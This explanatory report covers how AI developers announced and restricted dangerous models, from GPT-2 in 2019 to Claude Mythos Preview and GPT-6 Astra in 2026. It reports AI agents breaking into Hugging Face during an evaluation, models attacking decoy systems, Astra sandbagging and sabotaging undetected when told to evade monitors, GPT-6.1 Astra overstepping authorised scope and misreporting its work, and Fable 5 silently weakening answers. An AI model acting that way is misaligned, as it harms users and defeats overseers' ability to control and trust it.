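# Public reaction to releases of dangerous AI capabilities, and how developers announce them

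## What counts as a dangerous release, and who reacts to it

AI developers usually decide who may use a new model on commercial grounds. Since 2019, however, they have sometimes announced a model with a warning that it could do serious harm, and then withheld it, limited it to selected users or released it with extra protections. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did so in 2019 with a text generator called GPT-2. It did so again in 2026, as did its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both companies had built models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in the programs that most of the world's computers run.

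A developer that announces a dangerous capability is warning people about a product it hopes to sell, and it has usually tested the model far more thoroughly than anyone else. Much of the disagreement that follows comes from these two facts.

### Dangerous capabilities and dual use

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that its developer or an outside tester judges could cause serious harm. The threshold for serious harm has risen over time. In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that introduced GPT-2, the concern was deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, with possible misuses ranging from misleading news articles to spam. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of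 dollars. Most of what OpenAI feared from GPT-2 would probably not meet that definition. OpenAI now tracks three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself). It stopped tracking persuasion under the policy because the risk did not fit the criteria.

Most dangerous capabilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both protection and attack, or both research and harm. For example, some mistakes in large programs let an outsider crash a machine or take control of it. To find one, a person or a model reads the code, works out where an unexpected input might break it, and runs the program to check. Defenders and attackers do the same work until they find the flaw, and then the defender writes a repair while the attacker writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw. Exploits can also serve defense, since a maintainer may want a working one as proof that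 the flaw is real.

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, and it is most useful to an attacker while it stays unknown. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of them. One had been in FFmpeg, a widely used program for encoding and decoding video, for 16 years. Automated testing tools had run the line of code containing it five million times without detecting it. Anthropic attributed the model's skill at finding these flaws to its general ability at coding and reasoning. If that is right, a developer cannot easily remove this skill without also making the model less useful.

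Security researchers have an established procedure for individual flaws, called coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker privately and publish after a fix or a deadline. Anthropic followed a version of it, publishing only a cryptographic hash for many unrepaired flaws. A hash is a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about a text but can later prove that the text existed. The procedure does not fully apply to the model itself, because nobody can issue a patch for the ability to find flaws.

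### The choices open to a developer

The broadest option is full release, in which anyone may use the model without special restrictions. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can later switch it off or change the terms. But anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces, and nobody can recall the copies.

A developer can instead release a model with safeguards, measures that make it refuse, redirect or report dangerous requests. The developer can tighten or loosen them after launch, but they miss some dangerous requests and block some legitimate ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, where testers try to trick a model past its rules, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection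 back up the refusals. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to security.

Staged release means publishing a model in steps, by size or by group of users, while watching for misuse. OpenAI staged GPT-2 by size. According to MIT Technology Review, it began with a version 8% of the full size, then released one about a quarter of the full size, while research partners studied the whole model. With Astra, OpenAI staged the release by user group. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) described a limited set of organisations going first, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers to follow within days. Staging by user group is easier to reverse, because OpenAI can remove a group's access to Astra, whereas once people had downloaded a version of GPT-2, it could only withhold the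 next one.

Under restricted access, only approved organisations can use the model or its most dangerous functions. Anthropic chose this approach for Mythos Preview. In *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, Carvão (2026) called that decision a departure from earlier releases of this kind. A developer can revoke such access or widen it. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic launched an expanded programme with three tiers of access for security professionals. If someone stole a copy of the model's parameters, the developer would lose control as completely as if it had published them.

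The developer may also keep a model for internal use. That is easy to reverse in principle, but it still carries some danger. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and no public release was involved. A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) drew attention to the risks of developing and testing capable models internally.

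Last, a developer can cancel a planned release. It can reverse this decision later because it still has the model, but it cannot recover the time in which defenders might have used the model, or any lead it lost over competitors. Developers also cannot take back an announcement. Once a company has said publicly that a capability exists, rivals know it can be achieved.

### Capability thresholds and who applies them

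A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance in a developer's safety policy, that triggers stronger safeguards. Setting the level early is useful because the developer commits itself before it has a finished product and a reason to make exceptions.

OpenAI uses two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases a risk that already exists, and OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases one. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, so safeguards must be in place during development, whatever the plans for release. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

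- With no human intervening, it can find and build working zero-day exploits, at every level of severity, "in many hardened real-world critical systems".
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

A "hardened" system is one that engineers have deliberately strengthened against attack. The threshold gives no number for "many". When OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra met the threshold, its examples came from a browser's code engine, a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Those are demanding targets, but an outsider cannot tell from them where OpenAI set the threshold.

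The developer normally judges whether its own model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, then the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without it, but the board of directors can reverse leadership's decisions. Outside testers may take part, and their findings inform the decision. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing Astra.

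A developer can also change the policy itself. OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the rewrite was still under way on 18 August, two weeks before OpenAI placed Astra at that level. The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk.

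Like OpenAI, many developers keep this much discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. The scores involve judgement, and they measure companies' written policies, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. Still, vague commitments make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept them.

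### The announcement and its audiences

An announcement of a dangerous model usually includes a launch post for the public and a system card. The post describes the model and its danger, and explains who gets access. The card covers the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Cards are long, and few people outside the field read them, so OpenAI condensed Astra's card into seven points in a *Safety overview* (2026). These included the unwelcome finding that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor for misbehaviour than its predecessor's. Developers can also revise a card after news coverage has faded. OpenAI (2026) revised Astra's at least twice in the month after launch.

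Developers may also brief journalists separately and officials in private. Anthropic disclosed that it had been discussing Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive capabilities with US officials. Outsiders rarely learn what a company tells officials, or whether it matches what the company says publicly.

Members of the public mostly want to know whether they are in danger and whether they should do anything about it. Launch posts seldom give them much to do beyond installing updates. Most people hear about the announcement through the press, which needs something new and easy to compare. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported the Critical safety designation and OpenAI's claim to have overtaken Anthropic in the same few lines. Risk researchers use the term "social amplification of risk" for how media, institutions and groups increase or reduce public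 concern about a hazard.

Security experts want details they can check, but developers often have reason to withhold those details until someone has fixed the flaws. The experts tend to react within hours, before much independent testing is possible. The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for releasing the model but left open whether OpenAI should have done so. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, gave his view of Mythos Preview in the title of a launch-day post, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

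Customers want to know whether they can get the model, what it costs and how often the safeguards will interrupt them. Sellers address these concerns in their announcements. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) presented the restricted model as Anthropic's most advanced and stressed what it could do for security teams. Investors read the same material for signs of future revenue and of exposure to lawsuits, accidents or government intervention.

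Legislators look for evidence on whether new rules are needed, and sometimes hear it in person. OpenAI testified in Congress about synthetic media, including machine-written text, in the months after it announced GPT-2. Regulators need commitments specific enough to enforce. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. As Stelling and colleagues point out, the California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, so vague wording may reduce a developer's legal risk.

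### Six episodes, and four positions

Six episodes supply most of the evidence on how developers make these choices and how people respond, but the sources for three of them call for caution. The account of Claude Fable 5's safeguards comes from mythos.one, an unofficial site that tracks Anthropic's statements. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes the model as held back, which leaves a later release possible. The entry on Google's Gemini 4 Argon relies on Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026), and restricted access at launch does not by itself show that Google judged the model dangerous.

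| Date | Model and developer | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | GPT-2, OpenAI | Withheld the full model over fears of misuse and published a much smaller version; larger versions followed in stages |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic | Restricted access to partner organisations for defensive security work, with no plan for general availability |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Anthropic | Released it publicly with safeguards that send high-risk requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8 |
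| 7 August to 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Warned that it could not rule out the Critical level, confirmed that level on 1 September, then began a staged release with safeguards |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI | Shelved a planned public release |
| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon, Google | Announced it with restricted initial access |

People who have argued over these episodes hold four broad positions on what developers should do. A person can hold more than one, believing, for instance, that a danger is real and that the company describing it is also advertising.

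1. A developer that finds a dangerous capability should warn the public and hold the model back until defenders have had time to prepare.
2. The warnings work largely as marketing, so developers should stop trading on fear and publish claims that outsiders can check.
3. Restricted access does more harm than good, because it keeps a useful tool from most defenders and researchers while attackers find other means, so developers should release more widely.
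4. Governments should decide which models are safe to release and on what terms, and developers should submit to that decision.

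## GPT-2 in 2019: a language model held back over misuse

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research group, announced GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and it could write a plausible news story for a page or more. Given a two-sentence prompt about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a report that quoted an invented biologist from the University of La Paz. The model also described fires burning under water, and only about half of its attempts were reasonable even on popular subjects. AI researchers at the time usually published a model along with the paper describing it. OpenAI published the paper and a much smaller version of GPT-2, but withheld the full model, its training data and its training code.

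### The announcement and the headline

OpenAI said it held the model back because it was concerned that people would use large language models to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to give the field time to discuss the problem and promised to revisit the question in six months.

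According to The Next Web, OpenAI e-mailed selected journalists under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. About half of the e-mail was about GPT-2, and the rest was about the ethics of releasing such models in general. At least one newspaper also got to try the model. BetaNews' *Fake news* reports that the Guardian fed it the first line of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and got a plausible continuation.

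News coverage dropped most of the hedges. BetaNews kept one in its headline, which said GPT-2 "may be too dangerous to be released". In the Independent, Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019) reported that the software was too dangerous to make public, citing its creators. In November, Sophos' *AI wordsmith too dangerous to be released has been released* (2019) described this as the creators' initial judgement. By 2026, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quoted OpenAI as having declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", and Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* also attributed the judgement to OpenAI. But the words "too dangerous to release" appear neither in OpenAI's announcement nor in its updates of May, August and November 2019.

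OpenAI did withhold the model because of what people might do with it, but the headline stated as fact a danger that OpenAI was unsure about. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told reporters that people have to experiment with such a model to find out what it can do. OpenAI's representatives later explained that they had never known GPT-2 to be dangerous but had been unable to rule it out, and that they were more concerned about text generators as a class. The Next Web blamed OpenAI for mixing two stories in one e-mail, and journalists for putting alarming headlines on reporting that was mostly quite deep.

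### Why OpenAI did it

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis at Oxford, reconstructs the decision from interviews with OpenAI staff, identified by pseudonyms. They had been trying out GPT-2 during 2018 and grew more worried as training improved it. "Cameron", a senior member, remembered people telling him not to release it before the US midterm elections that November. A month or two later, he was in an airport generating fake news about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and was startled by how good GPT-2 had become.

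Cameron also called the decision "a symbolic thing". He wanted to change the field's habit of publishing everything while doing so would still look like a joke, because he thought the field would badly need new habits within five years. Competition with Google was also a factor. In January 2019, Google researchers had listed writing long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a related system. OpenAI's staff expected Google to publish as usual, and they wanted to frame the subject first.

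The interviews complicate the charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity, though the people interviewed have a reason to remember good motives. By their account, OpenAI wanted attention for a new way of publishing research, and Cameron said the staff knew the reception would be awful. OpenAI could also have wanted attention for itself, and the interviews are not enough to separate the two motives.

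### The quarrel among researchers

Specialists in language processing mostly reacted badly. The next day, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, summed up their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret only to generate hype. The first complaint was partly right, since GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a model that OpenAI had published months earlier. On a standard measure of how well a model predicts Wikipedia text, it improved the record only from 18.3 to 17.48 (lower is better), but on a test of whether a model can follow a long passage, it improved the record from 99 to 8.6.

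Other critics objected to the secrecy. One told Clark that OpenAI might as well call itself "AIGatekeeper". Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, joked that every new human can also spread fake news, so perhaps people should stop making babies. OpenAI's stated concern, however, was misuse at scale, and one person can write only so many fake comments in a day. The Next Web paraphrased the AI researcher Anima Anandkumar as being more worried about fake news about AI than about fake news written by AI.

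Shevlane's explanation for the hostility is that researchers compete for credit for new and powerful models, and a laboratory that calls its model dangerous is also calling it new and powerful. Many university researchers already felt that companies marketed their papers too well and collected too many citations, so they took the warning as a boast.

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard argued that his colleagues were missing the point, because the public cares about a system's effects on society whether or not it is technically novel, and showing that something is possible is usually the hard part. He estimated that a copy would cost about $100,000 and take at least a couple of months, which would give people time to prepare, as coordinated disclosure does for software flaws. But he ended undecided, because he also thought the most likely serious abuser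 was a foreign power, which could easily pay for a copy, while many of the people who might build defences could not.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, sided with OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). His main worry was astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. Fake comments in the American dispute over net neutrality had been easy to spot because nearly all followed the same format, but GPT-2 could make each one different at almost no cost. Zelikman expected someone to publish a copy within months and conceded that large companies and governments could build their own. He still favoured withholding the model, to give lawmakers a chance to respond and let the field practise on what he called a "toy example" before anything worse came along. He would have let some non-profit institutions study the model under contract.

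Howard and Zelikman agreed on most of the facts, including that copies would appear soon, but they disagreed about how useful a delay of a few months would be.

### Four releases and several copies

OpenAI first described its plan as a staged release in May.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million (OpenAI first gave 117 million) | Published with the announcement |
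| May | 355 million (first given as 345 million) | OpenAI judged that many others could already train a similar model |
| 20 August | 774 million | OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1,500 million | The full model; outsiders had already published comparable ones |

OpenAI's delay could work only if other researchers also held back, and nothing obliged them to. Hugging Face, AI21 Labs and the chipmaker NVIDIA trained similar models and withheld the large versions. AI21 thought OpenAI was overstating the risk of fake news but deferred to colleagues who had thought hard about it. According to Cameron, NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad press.

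In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had copied the full model and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it, using about $43,000 worth of computing time that Google had given him. Clark called him and described how propagandists might use such a model, which moved Leahy but didn't convince him. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of very advanced AI, argued that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that developers would one day need to hold back something far more powerful, and the field should get used to letting them. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept his copy private. The copy turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2.

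On 22 August, two days after OpenAI reported that no full-size copy was public, two graduate students at Brown University published one. They too had used free computing time from Google, which hoped to promote its own chips. Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success, and estimates that a malicious person would have had to wait four to seven months to download something similar to the full GPT-2. OpenAI said publicly that it continued the staged release to November to give the field a complete test case. Cameron admitted that the copies contributed to the decision to release.

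### What the partners measured

OpenAI worked with four research groups under agreements that barred them from using the larger models for anything but the agreed research. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Irene Solaiman and colleagues, 2019) describes the work. Researchers at Cornell University studied how credible people found the text. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had generated the samples and selected some of them, which OpenAI said was meant to simulate a modern disinformation operation. The 72% therefore reflects the person's choices as well as the model's ability, and readers would presumably have found unselected text less credible.

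Cornell also asked people to score text from different versions for credibility out of 10. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* (2019) reported scores of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. That is reasonable, but a developer that compares each version only with the one before can approve every step without considering the total increase. The score rose by 0.84 points from the 355-million version to the full model, and most of that rise came with the 774-million version, which OpenAI had released in August. The scores also show only how believable people found the text, not whether it would change anyone's vote.

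A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested a more specific misuse, writing extremist propaganda. They fine-tuned GPT-2, training it further on a narrower set of texts, to represent white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could write propaganda for each ideology, which showed that extremists could use GPT-2 in this way but not that any wanted to.

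OpenAI trained a second model to tell GPT-2's output from human-written web pages, and this detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need to be between 99.9% and 99.99% accurate. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human-written posts would flag 50,000 in every million, while one that was wrong 0.1% of the time would flag 1,000. Text from larger models was harder to detect, and fine-tuning made detection harder still. OpenAI published its detector to help other researchers, and acknowledged that it would also help people trying to evade detection.

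### The record on misuse

When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money), but it had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It added that it could not be aware of every threat.

This does not settle whether the delay was needed. The clean record could mean that GPT-2 was never very dangerous and OpenAI gained little by waiting, or that the delay kept the model from people who would have misused it. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed, since the original fear was of text that passes for human writing. A fair test would have required someone to release a similar model in full at the start, and nobody did. The nearest substitutes are the smaller versions, which the public had for up to nine months, and the Brown students'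 copy, which had been available since August. OpenAI knew of no abuse of these, which counts somewhat against the fear, but the record is short and such misuse is hard to see.

### Who may decide what researchers publish

Many AI researchers told Shevlane that their job is to work out what a model can do, and that they need access to the model to do so. Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington tried to show this with Grover, a system much like GPT-2 that his team designed to write fake news. The team found that it could adapt Grover to detect fake news as well. Zellers believed that not releasing such models was the biggest danger, because researchers would have no defense once adversaries built their own. Even so, his team withheld Grover's largest version from the public until September, but shared it before then with researchers who requested it by e-mail.

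OpenAI's policy staff replied that knowing how a model works is different from knowing how propaganda works. One told Shevlane that disinformation experts had some idea how such a system might help topple a government in East Africa, but nobody in AI did. A doctoral student at Berkeley who favoured open testing acknowledged that by the time researchers show a public model can be misused, it is too late.

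Shevlane doubts that openness always helps defenders more than attackers. But he thinks OpenAI weakened its scheme by giving so few outsiders access. The Brown students had first wanted to study GPT-2 and built a copy when they could not get access. Zellers's team had found the access OpenAI offered too limited for research.

Nobody had the authority to settle the argument. In March 2019 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit forum for companies and other groups, held a dinner with OpenAI where researchers and managers could not agree on whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that testers would not fear losing it if they reported something unflattering. Some researchers still recommended staged release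 by the time of *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), but it had also failed in a new way, through a leak. In 2022 the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion began by offering access on its own computers, and the model's parameters leaked 12 days later.

### GPT-2 as a precedent in 2026

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, commentators soon compared it to GPT-2. Two days later, Romero (2026) wrote in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* that the industry had come full circle. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, described 2019 as an earlier instance of the same routine and accused Anthropic of having played the media "like a fiddle". RubicOnline (2026), a student newspaper, noted both the fears of 2019 and the full release that November. By contrast, The Decoder argued that Anthropic had evidence OpenAI had lacked, namely thousands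 of software flaws.

GPT-2 is weak support for either side, because propaganda and software exploits do harm in different ways. Propaganda has to persuade people, so nobody could have tested GPT-2's effect on an election before releasing it. Governments were also already paying people to write propaganda, so GPT-2 mainly threatened to make it cheaper. An exploit either gives the attacker control of a machine or fails, so a tester can check much of the danger before release. The UK's AI Security Institute did so with Mythos and confirmed that it could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own, according to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*.

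A delay also helps more when the danger is a software flaw, because the software's maker can use the time to fix it. In 2019 researchers could improve their detectors and readers could grow more suspicious, but there was no flaw to patch. A delay might therefore achieve a good deal for Mythos even if it achieved little for GPT-2. For the same reason, the flaws Mythos found do not show that OpenAI was right to hold back GPT-2.

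The copying of GPT-2 may be more relevant to 2026. Two students with donated computing time published an equivalent model after six months, while OpenAI took nine to release the original. But cost slows copying, and GPT-3, the next model in the series, already took far more computing to train.

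## Three announcements of 2026: Mythos held back, Astra released, GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled

Unlike OpenAI in 2019, the developers that announced dangerous models in 2026 had working exploits, but they published very different amounts of evidence. OpenAI published almost none when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April

The public first learned of Mythos from a leaked draft in late March, and shares in cybersecurity companies fell. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April with a launch post for general readers and a long technical account for specialists, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

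In the launch post, Anthropic claimed that AI models could now outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity flaws, which affected every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such skills to spread soon, possibly to people not committed to using them safely. It wrote that the fallout for economies, public safety, and national security "could be severe."

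Anthropic did not estimate the size of that fallout, or how much a model like Mythos would add to the cost of cybercrime, which it put at around $500 billion a year already. It also used the announcement to argue that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. A reader can accept the evidence about software flaws and still reject that argument, because the tests had no bearing on it.

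The technical account was much more exact. Carlini's team put a program and its source code in a container, sealed off from the internet and other systems, and asked the model in a short prompt to find a security flaw. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain one. Separate copies of the model worked on separate files, starting with those rated most likely to have a flaw, and ran the program to check their guesses. A final copy read the bug reports and threw out those describing real but trivial bugs. Human contractors checked the most serious findings before Anthropic reported them to the program's maintainers.

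A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost less than $20,000. They found a 27-year-old mistake that let an outsider crash a machine just by connecting to it, along with several dozen lesser findings. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for a way to take over a machine remotely, and it had a working exploit by the next morning. Carlini and colleagues also reported that the model could not build a working exploit for a flaw in a program that runs virtual machines, and that the old flaw in FFmpeg would have been hard for anyone to use in an attack.

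The size of the jump depends on the measure. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The gap was far smaller on CyberGym, a standard benchmark of how well AI systems handle real software flaws, where *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports scores of 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic put more weight on the search for new flaws because a model may have seen old ones in its training data. That is a sound reason, but a company choosing among its own tests also has a motive to feature the most dramatic ones.

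More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched on the day of the announcement. Carlini and colleagues attributed this to their own checking, which they did to avoid flooding maintainers with reports. Many software makers had presumably not yet heard about the flaws in their programs, so the figure is not a good measure of how quickly they make repairs. The backlog left outsiders with very little to check, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledged. They promised to reveal the documents behind their published hashes within 135 days of reporting each flaw, but in April nobody could tell from a hash whether the flaw was serious.

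The launch post was also more confident than the technical account. Anthropic told general readers that the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, while Carlini and colleagues told specialists that they could not be certain how severe the flaws were. Contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The larger totals would hold if the remaining reports were equally reliable, but the 198 may not have been typical because Anthropic sent its contractors the findings that looked most severe.

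Press coverage gave an even larger number. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham, who led Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, said the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities". He was describing what the model could do, while the launch post described what it had already done, a difference readers were unlikely to notice.

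#### Who got in

Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners for Project Glasswing, its programme for using the model in defence: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could search their own software and open-source programs for flaws. Partners could also test their defences by attacking them. Anthropic asked its partners to share what they learned as far as they could, and promised a public report within 90 days.

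Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups. After the preview period, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. So Glasswing was a defensive project that also introduced some of the world's largest companies to an expensive product. This doesn't make the danger less real, and Anthropic published the prices.

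Anthropic hoped to eventually make models of the same class generally available. It first wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test them on a less dangerous Claude Opus model. It set no date for the wider release and did not say how well the safeguards would have to work. It also suggested that an independent body might one day take over security projects on this scale.

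First reactions were calmer than in 2019. The Axios headline gave Anthropic's decision and the reason for it, without calling the model too dangerous to release. Axios also reported, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small set of companies. If so, Anthropic was right that the skills would spread, and its lead was shorter than its announcement might have suggested. Simon Willison, an experienced developer, said on launch day that the restriction sounded necessary, but he had to rely mostly on Anthropic's account because few outsiders could try the model.

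### GPT-6 Astra, 7 August to 3 September

OpenAI began warning people about Astra before it had finished testing the model. On 7 August it announced that it had concluded "last night", based on expert assessments and results from the previous few days, that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. It gave no scores or examples. OpenAI said it was speaking so early to be transparent with the public and with safety and security specialists.

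"Cannot rule out" is a weak claim, because it can be true of a model that turns out to be harmless. OpenAI had used much the same reasoning about GPT-2. But with Astra, the company acted on the claim. It paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules, and it monitored the model's written reasoning wherever Astra acted on its own, including in training. People who want prompt warnings from developers will have to accept ones this vague, because the evidence comes later. Anthropic instead let partners use Mythos for several weeks, then announced the danger and much of the evidence together.

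OpenAI gave its evidence on 1 September, when it placed Astra at the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it built an attack that, once a browser opened a web page file, escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

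OpenAI did not name the browser or the operating system in those expert-led tests. It was also imprecise about how much the model did alone. The written threshold requires a model to find and build exploits "without human intervention". OpenAI's public explanation of the designation was that Astra could do so "without a person guiding each step", which would allow a person to guide some of them. OpenAI did not explain how much the experts leading the tests contributed.

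OpenAI also reported testing whether Astra would break the rules when given the chance. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July during a cyber evaluation, so the company took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and added decoys, surrounding systems that a model might attack instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best followed people's intentions.

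#### The launch and its headlines

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Five of the seven points in its safety overview described improvements or added protection, but OpenAI also explained how Astra had become harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without anyone noticing, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without being caught. Two days earlier, OpenAI had listed monitoring of Astra's reasoning among its protections without mentioning this weakness. It published the further details it had promised for launch, but anyone who read only the earlier post would have thought the protection was stronger than it was.

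OpenAI gave approved testers first access to Astra's advanced cyber functions, with more defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would get a more restricted version. OpenAI told users in advance that its safeguards might pause a task until they approved an action. According to aicentral in *Grounded*, Anthropic had been less open in June, when Claude Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests without telling the user.

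Axios's launch-day headline included another message from OpenAI, "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Semafor's headline led with the phased rollout. Neither headline mentioned the cyber danger, although Semafor covered the Critical designation in its report, and OpenAI did not mention AGI in its safety overview. Two headlines are a small sample, but OpenAI had already announced the danger on 1 September, so the AGI claim was newer by launch day. People who first heard of Astra on launch day could easily have taken it mainly as a breakthrough.

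### GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra. OpenAI did not launch the model, so there was no launch post. The concern was that the model did not reliably stay within what a user had authorised and did not always report accurately on what it had done.

Those problems were in the model's own behaviour, whereas the warnings about Mythos and the first Astra were mainly about what a malicious person could do with them. A model that oversteps its instructions can do damage while working for a well-meaning customer, so restricting access to trusted organisations would not remove the risk. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the first Astra for staying within its authorised scope. It had also promised "a willingness to slow down" when its protections were not good enough, and shelving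 the successor was consistent with that promise.

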